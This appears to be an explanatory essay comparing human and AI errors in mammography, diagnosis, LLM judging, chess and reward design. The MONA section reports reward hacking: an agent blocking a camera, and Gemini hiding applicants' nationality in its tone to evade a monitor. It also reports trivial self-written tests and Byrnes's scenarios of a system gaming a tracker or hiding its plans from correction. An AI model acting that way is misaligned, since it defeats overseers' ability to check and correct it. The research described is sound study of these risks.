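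*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the full results of a randomized Swedish trial that compared two ways of reading mammograms in 105,934 women. In the control group, two radiologists read each mammogram, which is the European standard. In the other group, an AI system first estimated the risk and highlighted suspicious areas. One radiologist then read the low-risk mammograms, and two read the high-risk ones.

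| Result | With AI | Two radiologists without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, as a share of all cancers found by the end of follow-up | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Healthy women correctly cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |

Interval cancers are cancers diagnosed between screenings. ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* (2026) reports a 12% reduction in interval cancers with AI, but the 95% confidence interval runs from a 35% reduction to an 18% increase, so the difference may be due to chance. The researchers had designed the trial to check that AI would not increase interval cancers by more than 20%, and the result meets that standard. The difference in the share of cancers found at screening was statistically significant (*p* = 0.031). Interim results had also shown that radiologists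 had 44% fewer readings to do with AI.

The counts are a reason for some caution about the first row. Screening found 76 more cancers with AI than without (338 compared with 262), but the AI group had only 11 fewer interval cancers (82 compared with 93). Many of the additional cancers might therefore not have caused symptoms within two years. Finding them early could still save lives, but some might never have caused harm, and only longer follow-up can distinguish these possibilities.

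Random assignment makes it very likely that the new way of working caused the higher detection rate. Women's later diagnoses also provided a check independent of the first reading. But the trial changed the triage, the number of readers and the highlighting at once, and no group had its mammograms read by AI alone. It therefore can't show that radiologists and AI together did better than AI alone, or how much of the gain came from their making different errors. The trial also used only one AI system and one type of mammography machine, and its radiologists were moderately to highly experienced.

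In Microsoft's diagnosis study of October 2026, the AI system was far more accurate than physicians, which leaves a person much less to add. The system, MAI-DxO, works through simulated cases by asking for information and ordering tests. EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) reports that it found the expected diagnosis in 83% of 304 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. Physicians found it in 36% with textbooks and online references, and in 22% without. On more typical emergency cases, the system scored 80% and physicians 47%.

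If doctors' and the system's errors on the difficult cases were unrelated, a doctor with references would be right on 36% of the cases that the system got wrong, or about 6% of all cases. The system would be right and the doctor wrong on about 53%. Someone who always knew which of them was right could raise accuracy from 83% to 89%, but a doctor deciding when to overrule the system would face almost nine times as many cases where doing so would introduce an error as cases where it would correct one. If doctors and the system tended to fail on the same difficult cases, there would be even less room for improvement.

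These figures apply to individual general physicians, as Reuters' *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose ‘sequentially’ like a doctor* (2026) notes, and a specialist might contribute more. The simulation tested the system and the doctors separately on prepared cases, so it can't show how they would work together or whether patients would recover. Doctors also notice things that a written case leaves out. Microsoft plans a hospital study in which patients will talk to the system and doctors will assess them independently. Researchers could then compare the two answers for each patient and calculate how much the errors overlap.

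### Language models that judge other language models

As models overtake people on more tasks, developers increasingly use one model to check another, and the same arithmetic applies. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measured how much language models' mistakes overlap. Their measure, CAPA, extends error consistency by asking whether two models choose the same wrong answer, and by using the probabilities they give to each option. Observed agreement is the chance that the two models would pick the same option if each drew its answer from its own probabilities. For questions with *n* options, expected agreement is

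*a*₁*a*₂ + (1 − *a*₁)(1 − *a*₂) / (*n* − 1),

where *a*₁ and *a*₂ are the average probabilities that the models give to the correct option. The rest of the formula is the same as for error consistency.

Suppose two models are always certain, each is right on 80% of questions with four options, and both are wrong on 12%. Their error consistency is 0.5 whatever wrong answers they choose. Their CAPA is 0.54 if they always choose the same wrong answer on those questions, and 0.19 if they never do. This difference matters for checking, because when the models choose different wrong answers, someone comparing their answers can see that at least one is wrong.

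Goel and colleagues had nine models judge whether the answers of 39 models to difficult exam questions were correct, without seeing the answer key. Judges gave higher scores to models whose mistakes resembled their own. This was partly because better models resembled the judges more, but the link remained after the researchers accounted for accuracy, with correlations from 0.35 to 0.65. For example, Qwen2.5-72B judged 71% of the answers from its smaller relative Qwen2.5-7B correct, and 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B. But on the multiple-choice version of the questions, the Llama model got 51% right and Qwen2.5-7B got 41%. Choosing a judge from a different company doesn't solve the problem if the two companies' models make the same mistakes.

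Different errors also helped when one model trained another. In a repeat of the weak-to-strong experiments with smaller models, students improved more on tasks where their mistakes overlapped less with the supervisor's. The students started at 75.1% accuracy and reached 82.5% after training on the supervisor's labels, or 86.3% after training on correct answers. If the students trained on correct answers had also got right everything their supervisors did, they would have reached 89.2%, so the weaker supervisors answered some questions correctly that these students missed.

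The researchers then compared 130 models and found that more capable ones made more similar mistakes, even across developers and after correcting for accuracy. The trend was stronger in models trained to follow instructions, and the difficulty of the questions did not seem to explain it. These were open models from early 2025 or before, answering multiple-choice questions, so the trend may not extend to the newest models or to long written answers. The study also found only correlations and didn't test the effect of making a model less similar to its judge. Still, the results are a reason to measure how much models' mistakes overlap before trusting a panel of them. The majority vote of the panel that took the test on Colombian law did worse than the panel's best member.

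### The advantages of a partner that errs as people do

A partner that is hard to predict can also be a problem, particularly when two players take turns. Chess researchers have studied this with Maia, a set of nine networks that Reid McIlroy-Young and colleagues introduced in 2020. The networks predict the moves of Lichess players rated from about 1100 to 1900, including their typical mistakes.

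Maia can serve as a practice opponent and as a model of a weaker partner. In *Designing Skill-Compatible AI* (2024), Karim Hamade and colleagues paired strong chess programs with Maia networks on the same side of the board. In one version of the game, a coin toss before each turn decides whether the strong program or its partner moves. In the second version, one partner names a type of piece and the other chooses a move with it. A conventional program may start an attack that wins only if every following move is exact, and then lose because its partner gets the next move wrong.

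The researchers trained chess programs to allow for their partner's likely moves. When paired with the same weak partners, these programs beat a conventional program that was stronger in ordinary chess. They had learned which positions their partner could handle, and this helped more than additional skill did. The partners were networks that imitate people, so the experiment supports the idea but did not test it with human players, who might also adapt to the program.

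Human-like errors have a different effect when the person makes the decision. In *Taking Advice from (Dis)Similar Machines*, Grgić-Hlača, Castelluccia and Gummadi (2022) first measured how often people were right about each of 150 cases. The tasks were to judge from a photograph whether someone was over 21, to predict whether a defendant would commit another crime, and to predict whether someone would want a second date. They then created artificial advisers that were equally accurate but made their errors on the cases people found hardest, the cases people found easiest, or at random. In the main experiment, 596 people answered each question, saw the advice, and could change their answer.

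| Measure | Errors on the cases people find hardest | Errors on the cases people find easiest |
|---|---|---|
| Advice that contradicted the person's first answer | 26% | 57% |
| Contradicting advice that people accepted | 43% | 26% |
| All answers that people changed to match the advice | 11% | 15% |

People rated the adviser with human-like errors as more useful, more predictable and about 6 percentage points more accurate than the adviser with unusual errors, although the two were equally accurate. They were also more willing to accept its advice when it contradicted them. But it contradicted them less than half as often, so the adviser with unusual errors changed more answers and improved people's accuracy slightly more. The statistical evidence for the difference in improvement was borderline.

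People accepted both good and bad advice more often from the human-like adviser, so their greater willingness to accept its advice was not a sign of better judgment. The adviser with unusual errors fell further short of its potential, probably because people lost trust after seeing it fail on easy cases. These advisers were deliberately extreme, and real ones would differ less. By contrast, *Advice from artificial intelligence*, a review, describes research in which people noticed when an AI's expertise complemented their own and used its advice more, though they did not always trust it more.

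### Coordinating with people and checking their work

Shared errors help when a partner has to anticipate what someone will do next, as at a four-way stop or in these chess games. In these situations, an unexpected action can do harm even if it would be the best choice for someone acting alone.

The same resemblance is a weakness when the task is to check someone's work. The radiologist in the earlier example is wrong about 20 scans in 100. A checker who is also right 80% of the time, but whose errors are unrelated, will disagree with the radiologist on 16 of those 20. If their error consistency is 0.5, the checker will disagree on only 8, and if it is 1, on none. As the checker becomes more like the radiologist, the two agree more often and both seem more trustworthy.

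A model can predict an error without making it, so developers can build a system that anticipates people's mistakes without sharing them. Hamade and colleagues' programs predicted their partners' mistakes and still looked for good moves. A system that reads scans could use one model of the radiologist's habits to predict which findings the radiologist will probably miss, and a separate model, trained on biopsies and later diagnoses, to judge what is there. The system could then warn the radiologist only about scans where the two models disagree, and show the evidence for each warning, because people are least inclined to accept advice that contradicts them on a case they find easy.

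## Choosing between human processes and outcomes people endorse

A developer building a model to read medical scans could train it to reproduce what radiologists do, follow their reasoning steps, or write reports they approve of on first reading. The developer could also train it to write reports that radiologists would endorse after checking the patient's later results and thinking the case over. Training a model to reason as people do, or to take only steps they approve of, sets a process target. A report that people accept after checking is an endorsed outcome, however the model arrived at it.

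These aims can lead to different reports on the same image, such as the chest scan on which most radiologists missed a large breast mass while looking for lung nodules.

| Target | What a model would learn to do with this scan |
|---|---|
| What people do | Mark the nodules and leave out the mass |
| How people reason | Search the lungs and judge each spot, finding the mass only if the search goes beyond the lungs |
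| What people approve when shown | Write a report that looks complete, with or without the mass |
| What people would endorse after checking | Report the mass |

Approval is a better target than imitation here, because most people recognize the mass once something directs them to it. But a reviewer given a tidy report on only the nodules has no particular reason to reject it. Checking would show whether the report missed anything, but it takes time and money, and for many decisions the result arrives years later or never. Developers therefore often supervise the process instead.

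### Right answers for wrong reasons

A model can reach a correct answer through bad reasoning. *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues, 2022) gives an example from GSM8K, a collection of grade-school word problems. A man goes out three times a day and changes his face mask twice each time, and the question is how many masks he uses in two days. The model correctly worked out that he uses six masks a day. It then wrote that "there are 2 days in a day", multiplied by two and got the correct answer, 12.

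The researchers trained the same language model in two ways. For outcome feedback, the model wrote 96 solutions to each problem, and they trained it on those that ended in the right number. For process feedback, they trained it to imitate complete solutions written by people. In the test, each model wrote 96 solutions per problem, and either a majority vote or a reward model selected the final answer. The researchers trained one reward model only on whether solutions ended in the right answer, and the other on 1,560 solutions in which people had marked the first major mistake.

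| Training | Method of choosing a solution | Wrong final answers | Right answers with a wrong step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right final answers | Majority vote | 23.5% | 19.8% |
| Human solutions | Majority vote | 22.3% | 11.4% |
| Right final answers | Reward model trained on final answers | 16.6% | 12.4% |
| Human solutions | Reward model trained on final answers | 14.8% | 4.4% |
| Human solutions | Reward model trained on steps | 14.1% | 3.5% |

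The two kinds of training led to nearly the same number of right answers, even though a final answer is only a few characters long and a human solution is several sentences. They differed much more in how often the reasoning was sound, but the last column is noisy. The 19.8% would be 7.9% if both raters had to find a mistake and 31.7% if one was enough, and that range overlaps with the range for the 11.4%.

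The reward model trained only on final answers learned more about reasoning than Uesato and colleagues expected. It agreed with people's judgments of individual steps 85% of the time, but with its own training labels only 77% of the time. They suspect that recognizing a bad step is easier than working out the answer. When they used this reward model to train the outcome-based model as well as to choose its solutions, the share of correct answers whose reasoning included a wrong step fell from 12.4% to 5.5%, with no human feedback on the steps.

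Outside mathematics, this may work less well because a bad step often leads to a good score. For example, a chatbot can raise its users' reported satisfaction by manipulating them. Uesato and colleagues therefore recommend outcome feedback where a reliable and complete measure exists, and process feedback elsewhere.

Process feedback doesn't remove errors that raters share, though. The raters in this study had a correct solution to refer to, but without one, raters who all believe the same false rule would mark a correct step as a mistake. The written steps may also differ from the computation that produces the answer, so a readable solution doesn't prove that the model reasoned that way.

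### Approving steps before seeing results

Supervising steps can also make results harder to game. Reward hacking, which means earning a high reward in a way the developers wouldn't want, is especially hard to notice when an innocent-looking step sets up a later one. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma et al., 2025) proposes a way to prevent this multi-step reward hacking even if nobody can detect it.

Ordinary reinforcement learning judges an action by its own reward *r*₀ and all the rewards that follow:

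*r*₀ + γ*r*₁ + γ²*r*₂ + …

The constant γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count. MONA (myopic optimization with non-myopic approval) replaces everything after the first term:

*r*₀ + *A*

*A* is an overseer's estimate of how useful the action will be later, made without seeing the result. The model can still learn long plans, but only ones whose steps make sense to the overseer.

In one test, a simulated agent had to push a box into a hole. A camera ended the game when it detected a box going in, but there were two boxes, and the agent could block the camera with one of them and then push both in. Each box earned 1 point and each step subtracted 0.01. Pushing in one box in 10 steps would earn 0.90, while blocking the camera and pushing in both in 30 steps would earn 1.70, so ordinary training favors blocking the camera. Under MONA, moving a box in front of the camera gets no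 approval, and the points it makes possible later don't count toward that move. The agent trained with MONA pushed in one box and stopped.

Another test used Gemini 1.5 Flash, a Google language model, to decide on invented loan applications. The model first rewrote each application without the applicant's nationality, then made its decision from the rewritten text. A monitor penalized any mention of nationality. Nationality predicted the correct decision every time, while cash flow predicted it 70% of the time.

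With ordinary training, the model scored higher than anyone could without knowing the nationality. Its summaries didn't mention nationality, but it had learned to convey it through tone. It described a Welsh teacher with $355 a year left after expenses as having a very low debt-to-income ratio, but warned that an English teacher with the same finances had very little disposable income. Changing only the nationality greatly reduced the model's score. The model trained with MONA scored about as well as possible without that information, and changing the nationality made no difference. The monitor's penalty probably didn't teach the ordinarily trained model to hide nationality, because the model also hid it when the researchers accidentally rewarded mentioning it.

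In a third experiment, the model wrote tests for a program and then the program itself. Ordinary training led it to write correct but trivial tests that poor programs could pass. With MONA, the model earned less reward in training but wrote programs that did better on separate, more thorough tests.

The overseer had to approve steps without knowing their results. When Farquhar and colleagues based approval on the decisions that a fixed copy of the model made from each summary, the loan model went back to conveying nationality. Results could reveal overseers' blind spots by showing that they had misjudged a step, but rewarding steps for their results gives the model a reason to game the results again.

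MONA also can't prevent a hack that takes a single step, such as flattering a user or writing a program that lists the expected test outputs. And it gives up good strategies that people don't understand. In AlphaGo's second game against Lee Sedol, top players thought the program's 37th move was a blunder and only later saw that it was brilliant. Farquhar and colleagues say that MONA would find such a move difficult or impossible to learn. The same would apply to the early corner invasions that Go professionals once taught their students to avoid. An overseer could consult a research team or a prediction market, where people bet on what will happen. But traders who noticed the hidden nationality might bet that the summary would score well.

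These experiments were small, and the language model tests had only two steps. Farquhar and colleagues intended MONA for systems whose plans people can no longer evaluate. They did not recommend it for the systems of early 2025, in which developers could still usually detect and fix reward hacking.

### Learning from consequences

In *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), David Silver, who led the work on AlphaGo Zero, and Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, argue that rewards should come from the consequences of an action rather than from human approval. These consequences could be exam results, heart rate or the measured strength of a new material. They point out that a rater usually judges an action before anyone knows its consequences. A model trained on these ratings can't discover a strategy that raters undervalue.

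Silver and Sutton use history to illustrate the danger of copying human thought. A model trained on people's reasoning from 5,000 years ago might explain a physical problem by spirits, and one trained on reasoning from 300 years ago would use Newton's mechanics. People got past each way of thinking by testing it against the world. Without such tests, Silver and Sutton write, a model becomes "an echo chamber of existing human knowledge".

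This limit applies to blind spots but not to random errors, which imitation can remove. Correcting a blind spot requires evidence from outside the raters' judgment.

People can still supply that evidence. In Silver and Sutton's example, an expert who judges a cake recipe is guessing at the result, while someone who has eaten the cake can report whether it tasted good. Patients' reports of knee pain are likewise evidence from people who have experienced the result.

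Rewarding an AI for the consequences of its actions is difficult because someone has to choose which consequences count. In *“The Era of Experience” has an unsolved technical alignment problem* (2025), the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes discusses an example from “The Era of Experience” in which a user wants to get fitter. If the reward depends on steps recorded by a fitness tracker, a capable system could attach the tracker to a paint shaker. If it depends on hours of sleep, the system could drug the user.

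Silver and Sutton anticipate part of this objection. They propose combining several measurements and adjusting the combination according to the user's feedback, so that people can correct a bad measure when it causes concern. Byrnes agrees that correcting errors as they appear works today, but he expects it to fail once a system plans well enough to anticipate the correction and hide what it is doing. A milder version of the problem already exists. The hospital software, for example, used the cost of care to measure patients' needs. User feedback can't fully solve this, because users can correct only the problems they notice. Silver and Sutton also say that the systems they propose may be harder to interpret and leave people fewer chances to intervene.

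### Proof and understanding in mathematics

Mathematics is an unusually clean test of these arguments because a computer can check a proof. Someone writes the theorem in a formal language such as Lean, and a program accepts a proof only if every step follows from the rules. Nobody has to find the steps natural or even readable. AlphaProof, a Google DeepMind system, started from about 100,000 formal proofs and generated 100 million more by working with such a checker. Silver and Sutton report that it proved theorems quite differently from human mathematicians.

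People still have to check that the formal theorem means what they intended. For example, Lean's standard library defines 1 divided by 0 as 0, so a careless statement about fractions may be easy to prove but not answer the original question. But once the statement is right, human-like reasoning adds nothing to the proof's correctness.

Correctness may not be the goal. In September 2026, 25 winners of the Fields Medal, the best-known prize in mathematics, published the declaration *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*. They accept that AI can now solve major open problems, but they object that solving problems is "only a tool and proxy" for understanding.

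The proxy used to work because solving a famous problem almost always required new ideas. Mathematicians then spent years discussing and simplifying those ideas until students could learn them from a textbook. AI can solve the problem without the new ideas or the years of work on them. The declaration warns that rushed announcements leave no time to isolate new methods or credit earlier work. It adds that mathematicians will lose the chain by which they pass knowledge to one another unless they are willing to develop AI's ideas. In *Protecting the Values of Mathematics as It Adapts to AI* (2026), Michael Harris, a mathematician at Columbia University, had likewise described expanding human understanding as the field's primary goal.

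Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician and AI researcher at Google DeepMind, disagrees in Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (2026). He accepts that the value of mathematics lies in understanding but argues that what counts as understanding changes. The classification of finite simple groups, for example, fills thousands of pages, more than any one person can fully absorb. Interpreting an AI system's output may similarly take many mathematicians.

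Both sides therefore want more than a correct theorem, and disagree about whether AI-generated proofs will lead to understanding. A model could find a proof without thinking like a mathematician and still learn to explain it well. A developer could test whether people who read the explanation can solve a related problem they couldn't solve before, which would make understanding a measurable outcome, at least in part.

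Most work has no equivalent of a proof checker. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with easily verified results and on open-ended ones. When they had leading AI agents carry out open-ended research, expert reviewers clearly rejected the resulting papers. These are first results, and they plan to repeat the test with newer models. Expert judgment remains the main measure of success on such tasks, so relying on it brings back the errors that experts share.

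### When human errors are the right answer

Some systems should copy human blind spots, because their purpose is to predict what people see or do. Image compression is an early example. People see fine detail in brightness better than in color, so for each block of four pixels, JPEG files commonly store four brightness values but only one value for each of the two color channels. That makes six numbers instead of 12, and most people don't notice the difference.

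Simple measures of image quality ignore this. If a program makes every pixel brighter by 10 units, the mean squared error is 100. If it randomly adds or subtracts 10 at each pixel, the error is also 100, but the first picture looks slightly brighter and the second looks grainy. Perceptual quality measures try to reflect the difference. LPIPS, which Richard Zhang and colleagues introduced in 2018, compares two pictures' representations in a trained network, roughly as

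*d* = Σ *w*ₖ (*f*ₖ(original) − *f*ₖ(copy))²,

where *f*ₖ is one of the numbers in the representation. The weights *w*ₖ can be fitted to people's choices of which distorted patch looks closer to an original. If people can't see a change, an ideal measure of this kind should ignore it.

The same measure would be a poor guide for compressing scans that a diagnostic model will read. To a radiologist, a compressed X-ray could look identical to the original and still have lost a faint pattern that the model needs.

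Simulated users should make human mistakes too. Suppose a phone company wants to know whether customers will notice the fees on a new web page. If 80% of real customers overlook them and simulated customers never do, a misleading page will pass the test. The simulation also has to preserve variation among people. Lowering a model's temperature until it always gives the most common answer would make every simulated customer overlook the fees, and the company would not learn that one in five real customers notices them.

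Predicting whether drivers will see a road sign, or whether radiologists will report a mass, works the same way. Recorded human behavior is the ground truth for these predictions, so a model that reproduces a human blind spot is predicting accurately.

### Judgments without an agreed answer

Value judgments are harder, because people don't agree on any independent ground truth. Suppose the chest scan also shows a tiny nodule with a 1% chance of being cancer. A biopsy could establish what the nodule is, but not whether the patient should go through repeated scans and months of worry to find out. Two well-informed patients may reasonably disagree about that. If a developer used doctors' majority opinion as the label, one patient's preference would count as an error.

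Asking what each patient currently approves of respects that difference, but a patient may misunderstand the 1% or be frightened that day. In *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (2020), the philosopher Iason Gabriel distinguishes several things an AI system could follow, including people's instructions, the preferences their choices reveal, and what they would want if they were rational and well informed. Philosophers call the last of these idealized preferences. Following them could correct the mistake of the customer who picks the more expensive phone plan, and perhaps also moral blind spots that most people in a society share.

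The usual objection is that "rational and well informed" doesn't specify a single procedure. A patient who reads survival statistics before other patients' stories may decide differently from one who reads the stories first. Long reflection may also change what someone values, and it isn't obvious that the earlier self should defer to the later one. As with inferring goals from behavior, observation alone can't show which procedure is right. A system could also abuse this standard by overriding a person's refusal and claiming that a wiser version of that person would agree.

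A more modest approach is to let people actually reflect. A clinic could explain the options, give the patient time, ask again, and let the patient reverse the decision later. This produces an answer the patient gave, though it won't reveal a perfect preference. For choices that affect many people, Gabriel looks for fair principles that people with different moral beliefs could endorse, without first settling which beliefs are true.

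The same uncertainty applies to a model's own values. Anthropic's January 2026 constitution, which describes how its Claude models should behave, generally puts not undermining appropriate human oversight ahead of the model's broader ethical judgment during the present period of AI development. The stated reason is that training is imperfect, so a current model may have mistaken beliefs or flawed values, possibly without being aware of them, and people need to be able to find and correct such errors. When the model is right and its overseers are wrong, this priority may leave the overseers' error uncorrected, but nobody can yet reliably tell those cases from the ones where the model is wrong.

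### Four questions for choosing a target

The choice between these targets is partly a comparison of gains and risks. Suppose that freeing a model from human approval is worth *G* more per case on average. In a share *q* of cases, it also causes a failure that nobody detects, at a cost of *L* each time. The freedom is worth having if

*G* > *q* × *L*.

If *G* is $20 and *q* is one in a thousand, an undetected failure has to cost less than $20,000. A developer can ask four questions to help estimate these quantities.

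The choice depends partly on whether someone can check the outcome. A proof checker brings *q* close to zero, unless the theorem is misstated. A measure that the model can influence, such as user satisfaction, may leave *q* high.

The choice depends partly on who uses the output. If another person has to learn from it, predict it or act on it, one benefit of a human-like process is that the output is easier to understand. A simulated customer is useful only insofar as it resembles real customers.

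If people's errors are mostly random, a copy of their averaged judgment may capture much of the gain without the extra risk. But the copy can't do this when people share a blind spot, and *G* can then be large.

One consideration is how much harm an undetected failure would do. A bad move in a practice game of Go does almost none, while a system that controls a company's accounts could do great damage before anyone noticed.

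| Task | Can someone check the outcome? | Cost of an undetected failure | Reasonable target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formal proof | Yes, by computer | Low for most theorems | Accepted proof, by any method |
| Explanation for students | Partly, by testing the students | Moderate | Understanding that the students can use |
| Simulated customers | Yes, against real customers' behavior | Moderate | What people do, mistakes included |
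| Reading scans | Often, but late | High | Later diagnoses, with evidence that doctors can inspect |
| Running a company's accounts | Only partly | Very high | Steps that people approve in advance |

The hardest number to estimate is *q*, because it counts failures that ordinary checks miss. A developer can take a random sample of cases and investigate them much more thoroughly. If *n* such checks find no failures, the true rate is probably below about 3/*n* (the upper limit of a 95% confidence interval), so showing that it is below one in a thousand takes about 3,000 checks. This assumes that the investigators would recognize a failure. Radiologists looking only for nodules could examine 3,000 reports and pass nearly every one that left out a breast mass.
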